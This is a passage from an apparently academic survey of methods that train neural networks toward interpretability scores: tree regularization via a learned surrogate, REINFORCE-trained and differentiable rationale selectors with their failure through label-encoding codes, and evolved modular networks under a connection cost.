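Tree regularization trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can imitate its answers. Wu and colleagues developed it in 2017, mainly for medical predictions, where a doctor may want to check an answer by hand. A person can follow a short chain of yes-or-no questions about a patient, but not the thousands of multiplications in even a modest network. They trained a surrogate to predict the length of that chain so that gradient descent could shorten it.

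### Calculating the score

The score depends on the main network's parameters $\theta$ and on a reference set of inputs from the training data. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Run the network on every reference input and round each predicted probability to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree to those answers. Standard software does this by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates the yeses from the noes. A minimum group size keeps it from splitting off a handful of examples.
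3. Prune the tree from the bottom up, removing each node whose removal lowers the error on held-out data.
4. Count the questions between the top of the tree and the answer for each reference input, and take the average.

The result is the *average path length*, $\Omega(\theta)$. Suppose a tree reaches its prediction after one question for 600 of 1,000 patients and after three questions for the other 400. The average path length is then $(600 \times 1 + 400 \times 3)/1000 = 1.8$. Wu and colleagues preferred this to the total number of nodes because a tree can have many nodes that only a few unusual patients reach.

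The path length has no usable gradient because the rounded answers, and with them the tree, change only when some probability crosses 0.5.

### Training the surrogate alongside the network

The surrogate $\hat\Omega$ is a network with one hidden layer of 25 units. Its input is the complete list of the main network's parameters, and its output is a predicted average path length. To fit it, Wu and colleagues save parameter vectors $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_J$ as the main network trains, calculate the true path length for each, and minimize the squared error:

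$$\min_\xi \; \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(\theta_j)-\hat\Omega(\theta_j;\xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon\,\|\xi\|_2^2$$

Here $\xi$ denotes the surrogate's parameters, and the last term penalizes large values of $\xi$. $J$ was usually 50 for the toy problems and 100 for the real data. The main network then trains on its task loss plus $\lambda\,\hat\Omega(\theta)$, with the surrogate held fixed. Because $\theta$ is the surrogate's input, backpropagation through the surrogate gives the gradient of the predicted path length with respect to the main network's parameters.

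Early in training, the surrogate has few saved parameter vectors to learn from, so Wu and colleagues added randomly drawn vectors and vectors from unpenalized networks trained from different starting points. Later, old vectors no longer resemble the current network, so they kept only those from recent epochs (passes through the training data). On the real datasets, they refitted the surrogate every 25 epochs.

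In their plots, the prediction follows the true path length closely on the toy problems. But a surrogate with 100 hidden units instead of 25 predicted extremely well for a few iterations and then quickly got worse. Two years later, the same group (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) reported problems with the original method in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models*. With some settings, even a single surrogate could not predict the path length, so the penalty failed. Repeated runs also often reached very different solutions.

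The main network learns from the surrogate's slope, so accurate predictions alone are also not enough for training. If the path length changes slowly, a surrogate that outputs the last measured value will have a small error but a useless slope. Something similar happened at high learning rates, where the surrogate memorized the path length from the last epoch and the true length swung between high and low. The true path lengths and accuracies of the finished networks are better evidence than the surrogate's prediction error.

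### Results on toy problems

The first demonstration used 500 points in a square, labeled by whether they lay above a parabola, with some labels near the curve flipped. The network had three hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, far more than the task needs, so that it would overfit without a penalty. Wu and colleagues compared tree regularization with two standard penalties on the parameters, L1 (the sum of their absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares).

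No strength of L1 or L2 regularization gave both a short tree and good predictions. When these penalties were strong, the boundary between the classes became a straight line. Tree regularization produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical segments, which a decision tree can copy with few splits. At average path lengths below 5, models trained with tree regularization predicted better than those trained with L1 or L2.

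A synthetic sequence task is more informative about the target property because the correct rule is known. Each time step had 14 yes-or-no inputs, half of them noise, and the label depended on the first input and a hidden state. Under a strong penalty, the tree tested only three inputs, and its rule was consistent with the one that generated the labels. Seven of ten runs from different starting parameters gave trees with the same structure.

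### Results on patients and speech

The real tasks used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. One dataset had hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and another had records of 53,236 people with HIV. The third had recordings of 630 English speakers, in which the network had to detect consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g".

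Wu and colleagues scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Tree regularization raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 over the alternatives at the same path length, both for sepsis (at 2 to 10 questions) and for speech (at 20 to 30). The gain was 0.03 to 0.15 for predicting dangerously low immune-cell counts in people with HIV (at 10 to 15 questions) and 0.03 to 0.05 for predicting which patients would have trouble taking their drugs as prescribed (at 19 to 25). On that last task, every method did badly with shorter trees.

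The full sepsis results show how much accuracy is lost by keeping the trees short. Each network predicts five outcomes, and the last column gives the sum of the five trees' average path lengths.

| Model | AUC, need for ventilation | AUC, death in hospital | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 0.698 | 32.5 |
| Standalone decision tree | 0.851 | 0.702 | 76.2 |
| 100-state network, no tree penalty | 0.878 | 0.733 | 94.2 |
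| Same, $\lambda = 70$ | 0.881 | 0.736 | 61.0 |
| Same, $\lambda = 2{,}000$ | 0.834 | 0.723 | 48.2 |
| Same, $\lambda = 5{,}000$ | 0.675 | 0.655 | 26.1 |
| 5-state network, no tree penalty | 0.880 | 0.736 | 45.4 |

A moderate penalty shortened the trees by a third without reducing accuracy, but they still required about 12 questions per outcome. Reducing that to about five made the network perform much worse than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs.

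In the last row, a network with 5 states and no tree penalty was about as accurate as the best penalized network, and its trees were shorter. The speech results were similar: a 5-state network reached an AUC of 0.945 with a path length of 49.3, while a penalized 75-state network reached 0.929 with 46.7. For HIV, however, shrinking the network to 5 states cut the AUC for mortality from 0.822 to 0.681. The method should therefore also be compared with smaller networks, not just with L1 and L2. On two of the three datasets, a smaller network would have achieved much of what the surrogate did, except where very short trees were needed.

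The speech result is good in that range. With $\lambda = 500$, the path length fell from 69.0 to 28.4 and the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.900. A standalone tree had a lower AUC, 0.867, and a longer path length, 59.2.

This comparison favours tree regularization, however, because the AUC is the network's, but the path length is measured on a tree that imitates it. Someone who follows the tree by hand gets the tree's prediction, which may differ from the network's. Wu and colleagues measured *fidelity*, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network agree. It was 81% to 93% for the sepsis outcomes, 84% to 93% for HIV, and 85% for speech. These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. If a network predicts a rare outcome for 5% of patients, a tree that never predicts it will agree with the network 95% of the time.

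A sepsis specialist found the trees helpful. The tree for ventilation used measures of breathing, which made sense. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low risk, which led to hypotheses about missing variables. The trees were useful here, but one expert's reaction doesn't test whether doctors can predict the network's answers.

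### One surrogate for each region

A single average can hide large differences between groups of patients. Training can lower it by giving everyone in an easy group the same answer, while the rules for another group stay long. Regional tree regularization, the main change in the 2019 work, divides the inputs into regions that an expert has chosen, such as surgical and cardiac patients. It fits a separate tree in each and penalizes the longest:

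$$\Omega^{\text{regional}}(\theta) = \max_r \,\Omega_r(\theta)$$

Penalizing the sum of the regions' path lengths, rather than the maximum, made the model give a single answer throughout each simple region. With the maximum, a region is no longer penalized once it is simpler than the others. Because a plain maximum is hard to optimize with gradient descent, Wu and colleagues used sparsemax, a smoother substitute that can still give simple regions a weight of exactly zero. Each region has its own surrogate, which takes the model's whole parameter vector as input.

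They tested this on a toy problem with five side-by-side regions and 250 training points. Without a penalty, the network was 83.0% accurate, with an average path length of 17.9. A single tree penalty for all inputs gave 84.5% accuracy and a path length of 6.3, and the regional penalty gave 93.1% and 8.2. Part of the gain probably comes from the region boundaries, which the other two networks did not have.

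Training several surrogates was harder than training one, and the fixes are useful for any surrogate of this kind. Wu and colleagues replaced the random parameter vectors with weighted averages of recent ones, which lowered the mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. Tree-fitting software often considers a random subset of inputs at each split, so the same network could get a different path length each time a tree was fitted. Fixing the random seed cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024. They also pruned every tree and kept the learning rate low.

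Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) add in a longer paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, that they had tried to do without a surrogate. They estimated gradients from perturbations and used Nelder–Mead, a classic search algorithm, but these methods were either far too slow or prone to getting stuck. Optimizing without a surrogate may deserve another try now that evolution strategies work on pretrained language models, although the networks in this work start from random parameters.

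### Attempts by other groups

In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) reran the original method on eight datasets. It gave the best results of any penalty on the parabola dataset but produced usable results on only two others. On the rest, they had trouble getting a stronger penalty to shorten the trees. They were proposing a rival method, so they may have tuned this one less carefully, but their results are consistent with the later admission that the original surrogate was unreliable.

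The method worked better in a study of electrical grids. In *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to predict whether a grid stays stable after a fault. They gave the tree extra inputs based on the physics of power systems. Raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 1 lowered the network's accuracy from 97.1% to 94.3% but raised the tree's accuracy from 83.2% to 92.6% and its fidelity from 84.7% to 97.1%. Their version of the original method showed the same pattern, with slightly lower numbers.

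Reports of how much tree regularization slows training also differ. On the speech task, Wu and colleagues measured 2,116 seconds per epoch with L2 and 3,977 seconds for an epoch with tree regularization in which the surrogate was refitted. With the refitting spread over 25 epochs, the average was 2,191 seconds, less than 4% above L2. Schaaf and colleagues found tree regularization 30 to 70 times slower than their own penalty, probably because their networks and datasets were small, so the surrogate took up most of the time.

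### How a network can look simple without being simple

The surrogate's errors are easy to detect, because anyone can fit a new tree and calculate the true path length. It is harder to notice when path length is a poor measure of simplicity.

The training objective rewards short paths but has no term for fidelity, so a short tree may imitate the network poorly. Suppose a network's answers form a fine checkerboard, with squares smaller than the minimum group size. No single question separates the yeses from the noes, and pruning may remove every split. The path length would then be zero, which is the best possible score, even though no small tree can describe the network. Measuring fidelity would reveal the problem, because it would be close to 50%.

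A tree can have high fidelity to an inaccurate network. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty weight to 100, the tree agreed with the network 99.1% of the time, but the network was right only 42.1% of the time.

Both measures can miss strange behavior on rare cases. For sepsis, every final group in the tree had to contain at least 1,000 examples. The training data had 7,070 patients with about 15 hourly records each, or roughly 106,000 examples, so the tree could not give a separate answer to any group smaller than about 1% of them. A network could apply a strange rule to such a group and still have a short tree and 99% fidelity. It could also do this with patients unlike any in the reference set.

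Rounding also discards information, so Wang and colleagues fitted their trees to the predicted probabilities. In their example, a case's predicted probability of stability rises from 53% to 97% during training, but the rounded answer is "stable" throughout, so the explanation need not change.

Complexity can also move to a part of the model that the score leaves out. Wu and colleagues built a hybrid in which a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that assigns each time step to one of a set of states, makes the basic prediction and a recurrent network corrects it. The tree imitates only the correction. On speech, the most heavily penalized hybrid had a path length of zero and an AUC of 0.913, because the 50-state Markov model was making the predictions by itself. Wu and colleagues explain that they chose this design because people can inspect the states, but the hybrid's path lengths are not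 comparable with those of a network on its own.

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) objects that even a faithful tree cannot explain how the network reaches its decisions. That is correct, but Wu and colleagues aimed only to make the network's answers predictable.

A shorter tree is also not always more informative. For a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, Schaaf and colleagues obtained a tree whose only test was whether the mushroom has no odor. A tree with an average path length of 6.1 was still readable and showed much more about how the features combine.

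### Scaling up, and ways around the parameter vector

The surrogate used by Wu and colleagues has few layers and units but more parameters than the main network, because each of its 25 hidden units has a weight for every parameter of the main network. They had expected it to be much smaller than the main network. The 100-state sepsis network had 41,400 parameters, so the surrogate's first layer had just over a million weights. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 units in the first layer of their surrogate for a network of 126,452 parameters, so that layer had about 126 million weights. Its predictions were initially off by an average of 1.12 questions. Adding noisy copies of the saved parameter vectors to its training data reduced the average error to 0.72.

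If the main network has a billion parameters, a surrogate with a 25-unit first layer has 25 billion weights in that layer. They take up 100 GB at four bytes each, or about 400 GB with the gradients and running averages that the Adam optimizer stores. A hundred saved parameter vectors would take another 400 GB. Computation is less of a problem, because the surrogate runs once per update while the main network runs on a whole batch of data.

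The shortage of examples is a worse problem than the shortage of memory. A hundred parameter vectors differ in at most 99 independent directions, so they contain no direct information about how the path length changes in the remaining directions, which number almost a billion. The 2019 improvement, which uses weighted averages of these vectors, fills in the space between them but adds no new directions. Random noise adds some, but covering a billion of them would take far too many tree fits.

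Schaaf and colleagues avoid the surrogate altogether. Their L1-orthogonal penalty is an ordinary formula on each layer's weight matrix $W_l$:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_l \|W_l\|_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\|_1$$

The first term pushes most weights toward zero, so that each unit depends on few inputs and its boundary runs parallel to an axis, as a tree's boundaries do. The second term keeps the units from all depending on the same inputs. Gradient descent can use this formula directly. Training with it produced short trees with at least 90% fidelity on the seven real datasets, but it did poorly on the parabola, which has only two inputs. The formula has an exact gradient, but it is a less direct score because no part of it measures a tree.

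Another option would be to keep the path length but give the surrogate the main network's predicted probabilities on the reference set instead of its parameters. The tree depends on the parameters only through the network's predictions on that set. With 1,000 reference inputs, the surrogate would need 25,000 first-layer weights, however large the main network was, and backpropagation could carry its gradient through the probabilities to the parameters. The surrogate's input would also stay the same when two hidden units were swapped along with their connections, a change that alters the parameter vector but none of the predictions. However, the main network would have to run on the reference inputs at every update. The tree would also still need inputs that mean something to a person, such as blood pressure or age rather than individual pixels.

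## Rationales: choosing input words with REINFORCE

One way to explain a model's decision about a text is to highlight the few words it was based on, called a *rationale*. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model that has to choose its rationale before it predicts. One network, the *selector*, reads the whole text and picks some words. Another, the *predictor*, receives only those words and makes the prediction. The training data do not show which words to select, so the selector learns from the predictor's errors and from a penalty on long or scattered selections.

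### The objective and its gradient

Let $x$ be a text of $n$ words. The selector gives each word $t$ a probability $p_t$ and then samples $z_t$, which is 1 if it keeps the word and 0 if it drops it. If $y$ is the true rating and $f$ is the predictor, the cost of a selection is

$$\text{cost}(z) = \underbrace{\|f(z,x)-y\|^2}_{\text{prediction error}} + \lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_t z_t}_{\text{words kept}} + \lambda_2\underbrace{\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|}_{\text{breaks}}$$

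The last term counts the switches between keeping and dropping words, so it favors phrases over isolated words. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ in their main experiment, so selecting three neighboring words from the middle of a review adds a penalty of $3\lambda_1 + 2\times 2\lambda_1 = 7\lambda_1$, while selecting three isolated words adds $3\lambda_1 + 6\times 2\lambda_1 = 15\lambda_1$. The interpretability score is high when a short selection predicts well. The target property is that the selected words explain the prediction.

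Once the selection is fixed, the predictor's error changes smoothly with its parameters, so the predictor has an ordinary gradient. The selector affects the cost only through $z$, and sampling $z$ blocks the selector's gradient, as it does with sampled text. The average cost over all selections changes smoothly with the selector's parameters, but computing it exactly would require summing over every possible selection, and a typical beer review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ of them, or about $4\times10^{43}$.

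Lei and colleagues instead sample a few selections and use REINFORCE. If the selector chooses each word independently, the gradient estimate for word $t$ is

$$\text{cost}(z)\,(z_t - p_t)$$

This is the gradient with respect to the raw output that a sigmoid turns into $p_t$. All 145 words share the same cost, whether or not they affected the prediction. Because the cost is never negative, every update makes the kept words less likely to be selected, especially when the cost is high. A useful word becomes more likely relative to the others only because selections that include it have a lower average cost, and it takes many samples for this difference to show. Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction only as a possible extension.

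### Results on beer reviews

The main experiment used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where people rate a beer's look, smell and palate separately. These ratings were the model's only training labels. Lei and colleagues tested the model on 994 reviews in which people had labeled each sentence with the aspect it describes. They measured precision, the share of selected words that come from sentences about the right aspect.

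The best selector reached 96.3% precision for look while keeping 14% of the words. For smell and palate it kept 7% of the words and reached 95.1% and 80.2%. An attention model gives every word a weight, and selecting its highest-weighted words gave lower precision (80.6% for look, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate). Both versions of the selector had low precision in the first few epochs and improved after a period of exploration.

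These are good results, but precision mostly tests whether the selector can find the right topic. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a beer review often covers each aspect in a single sentence, so a selector can find that sentence by the words it contains. Ratings of different aspects were also correlated, at 63.5% on average, so a sentence about smell helps predict the rating for look. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

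The results are less consistent on another task, finding similar questions on the forum Ask Ubuntu. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, selections containing 11.6% of the words gave slightly better rankings than the full text (54.6 against 53.0 on a 100-point scale). When Yu and colleagues reran the method without first training the network to predict question titles, the selections did much worse than the full text (43.6 against 51.6).

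### Reducing the noise

INVASE, a method that Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, developed for choosing input variables, adds a third network as a baseline. The baseline network predicts the label from all the inputs. The reward for a selection $s$ is

$$\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid x_s) - \log q_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) - \lambda\,|s|$$

Here $x_s$ is the selected inputs, $|s|$ is their number, and each $q$ is the probability that a network assigns to the true label. Suppose a patient's record is so ambiguous that a network given all of it assigns the true outcome a probability of only 0.5. A selection that keeps all the useful information then scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, which is low even though no selection could do better. Subtracting the baseline raises this score to 0, before the penalty for length.

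This is an actor-critic method. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) describes the selector as the actor and the predictor as the critic. Yoon and colleagues report that INVASE clearly outperforms earlier methods on synthetic and real data, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

L2X avoids REINFORCE with a continuous relaxation. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, designed it to explain a finished model by finding the $k$ inputs that best preserve the model's answer. To choose one input, L2X adds random noise $G_i$ to each log-probability and computes

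$$C_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the result is to a hard choice. At Chen and colleagues' value of 0.1, two words whose noisy log-probabilities differ by 0.5 get weights of 0.993 and 0.007. To choose up to $k$ words, L2X draws weights $k$ times and gives each word the largest of its $k$ weights.

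On movie reviews, the original model gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when it saw only the ten words L2X chose. Crowdworkers who saw only those words agreed with the model on 84.4% of reviews. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work to support the claim that the relaxation has lower variance than REINFORCE, but their own experiments compare L2X only with other attribution methods.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, did run a direct comparison. They wanted smooth gradients but also weights of exactly 0 and 1, so that the model could drop a word completely. Their method starts from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into a weight $h$ in two steps:

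$$k = \big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad h = \min\big(1,\max(0,\,1.2k-0.1)\big)$$

The selector outputs $a$ and $b$ for each word. The second step stretches $k$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $a=b=0.5$, the weight is exactly 0 about 16% of the time, exactly 1 about 21% of the time, and in between otherwise. A formula gives the expected number of kept words, so the length penalty has no sampling noise.

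The table shows precision on beer reviews. All methods kept 13% or 14% of the words for look and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, from Lei and colleagues | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| REINFORCE, from Lei and colleagues | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| REINFORCE, rerun by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| Differentiable weights, from Bastings and colleagues | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

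On a harder task, sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment, the differentiable model was 45.8% accurate when it kept about 40% of the words. The REINFORCE model reached 42.2%, and a model given every word reached 47.4%.

Lower variance is a likely reason for these gains, but the two models also differ in other ways. The differentiable model can partially keep a word, and it automatically adjusts its length penalty to select a target percentage of words. When Bastings and colleagues tried this adjustment with REINFORCE, training became unstable and sometimes ended with the model selecting every word.

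### Passing the label in code

In this design, an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words the selector keeps, because the selector processes the whole text. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) lists as an advantage that unselected words are guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction, but this is true only of the predictor, which never receives them.

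Suppose the task is to label reviews as positive or negative, and every review contains both commas and periods. The selector reads the review, works out the label by itself, and keeps one comma if the review is positive or one period if it is negative. The predictor learns that a comma means "positive" and a period means "negative", so it is always right, but the rationale doesn't show which words made the review positive or negative.

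This code scores better on the objective than an honest rationale, even one that predicts the label perfectly. With $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$, one punctuation mark in the middle of the review adds a penalty of $\lambda_1 + 2\times 2\lambda_1 = 5\lambda_1$, while an honest 20-word phrase adds $24\lambda_1$. Raising the length penalty, which is meant to make rationales more readable, increases the code's advantage.

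A selector can encode more classes without keeping more words. In a 145-word review, the position of a single kept word can distinguish 145 labels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that if the inputs determine the label exactly and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution selects at most one input per example. When the label is uncertain, the selector can encode different probabilities by selecting different combinations of inputs.

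Yu and colleagues looked for such codes in beer reviews. They limited the original method to short rationales and found that it tended to select color words, such as "dark-brown" or "yellow". Most reviews of a beer's look begin with its color, so the selector may have used some colors to signal a good rating and others a bad one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text. This suggests a code, but color could also be real evidence of the rating, since some drinkers may prefer dark beer.

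Yu and colleagues got a clearer result with a modified selector. They trained a classifier on the full text and gave its predicted label to the selector, so the selector could more easily pass on the label. They then trained an extra predictor on the words the selector had left out, without letting this predictor influence the selector.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
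|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Given the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Given the predicted label, with an adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that knew the label almost matched the 87.1% accuracy of a model with the full text. But the words it left out were also nearly enough to predict the label. They were more useful than the words left after random removal, so the selector had removed very little of the real evidence.

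Yu and colleagues' remedy is the adversary in the last row, a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words while the selector is training. The training objective penalizes the selector unless the predictor does better than this adversary by a set margin. This discourages the punctuation code, because the code leaves all the evidence in the words the adversary sees. Yu and colleagues still train the selector with REINFORCE, but they base the reward on accuracy instead of the predictors' losses so that it stays bounded.

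After this training, two human evaluators also found the unselected words less informative. They judged that they had too little information to decide in 54.0% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the original method. But the unselected words still predicted the label 73.6% of the time, probably because a limit of about eight words per rationale excludes some of the evidence. A selector could also still include both the real evidence and a code in the same rationale.

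### Testing with an independent predictor

Jethani and colleagues check the selected inputs with a predictor that has never trained on the selector's choices. Their method, EVAL-X, trains a separate network on random subsets of the inputs, keeping or hiding each input by a coin toss:

$$\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_\eta(y\mid x_r)\big]$$

$x_r$ is the randomly kept part of $x$, and $\eta$ denotes the new network's parameters. In the punctuation example, this network receives commas about equally often from positive and negative reviews. Given only a comma, it can do no better than chance, so accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. An earlier test called ROAR retrains a predictor on the selected inputs, so the predictor could learn the same code and the test would not detect the problem.

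In the clearest demonstration, Jethani and colleagues tuned each method on the MNIST digits to select as few pixels as possible while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of that of a model that saw the whole image.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

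L2X could identify the digit from a single pixel because its selector had already classified the image and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. The tuning rule makes this more likely because it selects the setting that gives the most compressed explanation, so Chen and colleagues' larger selections may not be as bad. EVAL-X is also less reliable for tiny selections. Its training randomly keeps each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, which leaves about 392 and almost never just one, so the network has to extrapolate to single pixels. The 11.4% is still believable here, because one pixel says little about which of ten digits an image shows.

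Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains its own predictor the same way EVAL-X is trained. The selector still learns from the predictor's results, but the predictor does not learn from the selector's choices, so the two cannot learn a shared code. The selector trains with REBAR, a form of REINFORCE that uses a continuous relaxation as a baseline to reduce variance.

In a study of chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the methods' selections by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four, and L2X came last with 3.57. L2X also did poorly under EVAL-X, where its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

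On MNIST, there is still a seven-point gap between REAL-X's own predictor and EVAL-X, although both networks learned from random subsets. The selector probably found selections that suited the quirks of the predictor it trained against. A final check should therefore use a predictor that wasn't used to train the selector, even if the training method already rules out a shared code.

### What a better optimizer cannot fix

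REINFORCE's noise is a plausible cause of the poor early rationales and of the instability when Bastings and colleagues tried to control the rationales' length. It may also explain why INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit in MNIST, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization with many inputs.

The codes come from training the predictor on the selector's choices, not from REINFORCE. L2X produced the most extreme code without using REINFORCE. BASE-X, a control that Jethani and colleagues added, has the same gradient estimator and length penalty as REAL-X, but its predictor learns from the selector's choices. It scored 30 points lower than REAL-X when evaluated with EVAL-X. A more accurate gradient for the same joint objective would only make it easier for training to find such a code.

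Worse optimization sometimes gives a better explanation. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die, and a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines which other evidence matters. A heart scan is informative if troponin is high, and a chest X-ray is informative if it is normal. The selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer the blood result from which one it receives, so the explanation omits troponin even though the prediction depends on it.

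Jethani and colleagues proved that the best solution leaves out such inputs. They tested this on three synthetic datasets where one variable determines which others matter. INVASE selected that variable in 38% to 47% of cases, although a perfectly optimized version would never select it. REAL-X selected it every time but included somewhat more irrelevant variables.

Genetic search has a similar limit. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) evolves a population of selectors and evaluates each with its own predictor. This is meant to prevent interlocking, in which a predictor adapts to a poor selector and the selector is then under little pressure to improve. Genetic search also allows penalties that have no gradient. But if each predictor learns from its own selector's choices, it can still learn a code from them.

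A rationale can be bad even when the choice of words does not encode the label. Chang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Invariant Rationalization* that choosing the most predictive words also picks up misleading correlations in the data. In the original beer reviews, for example, a sentence about smell helps to predict the rating for look. EVAL-X would not expose this, because its network learns the same correlation. Chang and colleagues instead require a single predictor to be the best one in several environments, so a correlation found in only some of them is of little use.

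*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* connects this problem to codes, arguing that the selection process can create a misleading correlation even in clean data. In the punctuation example, commas are unrelated to the label in the original reviews but predict it perfectly in the selected text. Among earlier remedies, the paper rates FR highest at preventing codes. FR makes the selector and predictor share the part of the network that reads the text. Another method, DR, gives the two networks different learning rates.

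Recent work with language models often replaces the list of selected words with written text. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained such reasoning with GRPO and found that adding a faithfulness reward gave no improvement beyond the variation between runs. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has a model reason about how some passages lead to an answer, then combine the useful information into a short narrative. This model can work out the answer before it chooses its evidence, like Yu and colleagues' selector that knew the label. It also writes the evidence in its own words, so it could state the answer outright. EVAL-X would be hard to apply here because random subsets of the original passages do not look like a rewritten summary.

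## Evolution and other search for modular or readable networks

A rationale applies to one input, but some interpretability scores, such as how cleanly a network divides into modules, describe the whole network. REINFORCE cannot improve such a score, but a trainer can make variants of the network, score each one and keep those that do well. How much searching is practical depends mostly on how long one evaluation takes, which ranges from about a millisecond to the time needed for a round of tests with people.

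### Evolving modules with a connection cost

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether brains and other biological networks are modular as a by-product of pressure to limit connections. The simulated networks had eight inputs, like a retina with eight pixels, and had to determine whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right half. A network could, but did not have to, solve the two halves separately and then combine the answers.

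The networks had up to 14 hidden units, and every weight was a small whole number, so there was no gradient. Each run started from 1,000 random networks and lasted 25,000 generations. Fitter networks left more copies, with random changes to their connections. In 50 runs, fitness was the share of the 256 possible images that a network answered correctly. In another 50, the algorithm also favored a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. It preferred a network that was at least as good on both scores and better on one, rather than adding the scores together. It ignored the cost in a random three quarters of comparisons so that performance counted for more.

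Clune and colleagues then measured modularity with a standard quantity called $Q$. It compares the connections that stay inside a group of units with the number expected from random wiring, using the division into groups that gives the highest value:

$$Q = \max_{\text{divisions}} \sum_{s}\left(\frac{e_s}{m} - \frac{o_s\, i_s}{m^2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of connections in the network, $e_s$ is the number that stay inside group $s$, $o_s$ is the number that start in it, and $i_s$ is the number that end in it. If the best division has two equally connected groups, $Q$ is the share of connections that stay inside a group minus one half. In that case, a $Q$ of 0.4 means that 90% of connections stay inside a group.

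| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |

Evolution acted on the connection cost and never on $Q$, so the rise in $Q$ did not come from training on it directly. The rise is still weaker evidence than it looks, because networks with low connection costs tend to have a higher $Q$ even when their wiring is random, and the connection cost also raised $Q$ on a task that needs all eight inputs together and has no natural halves. The last two rows are more convincing because they show whether the modules match the parts of the problem, which they did not in 44% of the runs with a connection cost.

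Selecting for performance alone doesn't produce modules. Networks with perfect performance exist at many combinations of connection cost and modularity, so a modular network has no advantage. When Clune and colleagues made removing connections ten times as likely as adding them, the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. Modules made networks easier to change. When the question switched from "both halves" to "either half", networks evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks evolved without it.

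One evaluation took 0.0013 seconds, so a run of 25 million evaluations takes about nine hours on one processor, and all 100 runs take about 38 days. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that a connection cost also produces modules made of smaller modules. Clune and colleagues say that functional modules make evolved networks easier to understand, which is plausible, but they did not test this on people.

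### Adding neuron swaps to gradient descent

A connection cost can have a gradient if the weights vary smoothly. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Seeing is Believing*, gives every neuron a position on a plane and adds a penalty to the task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{j,k} d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|$$

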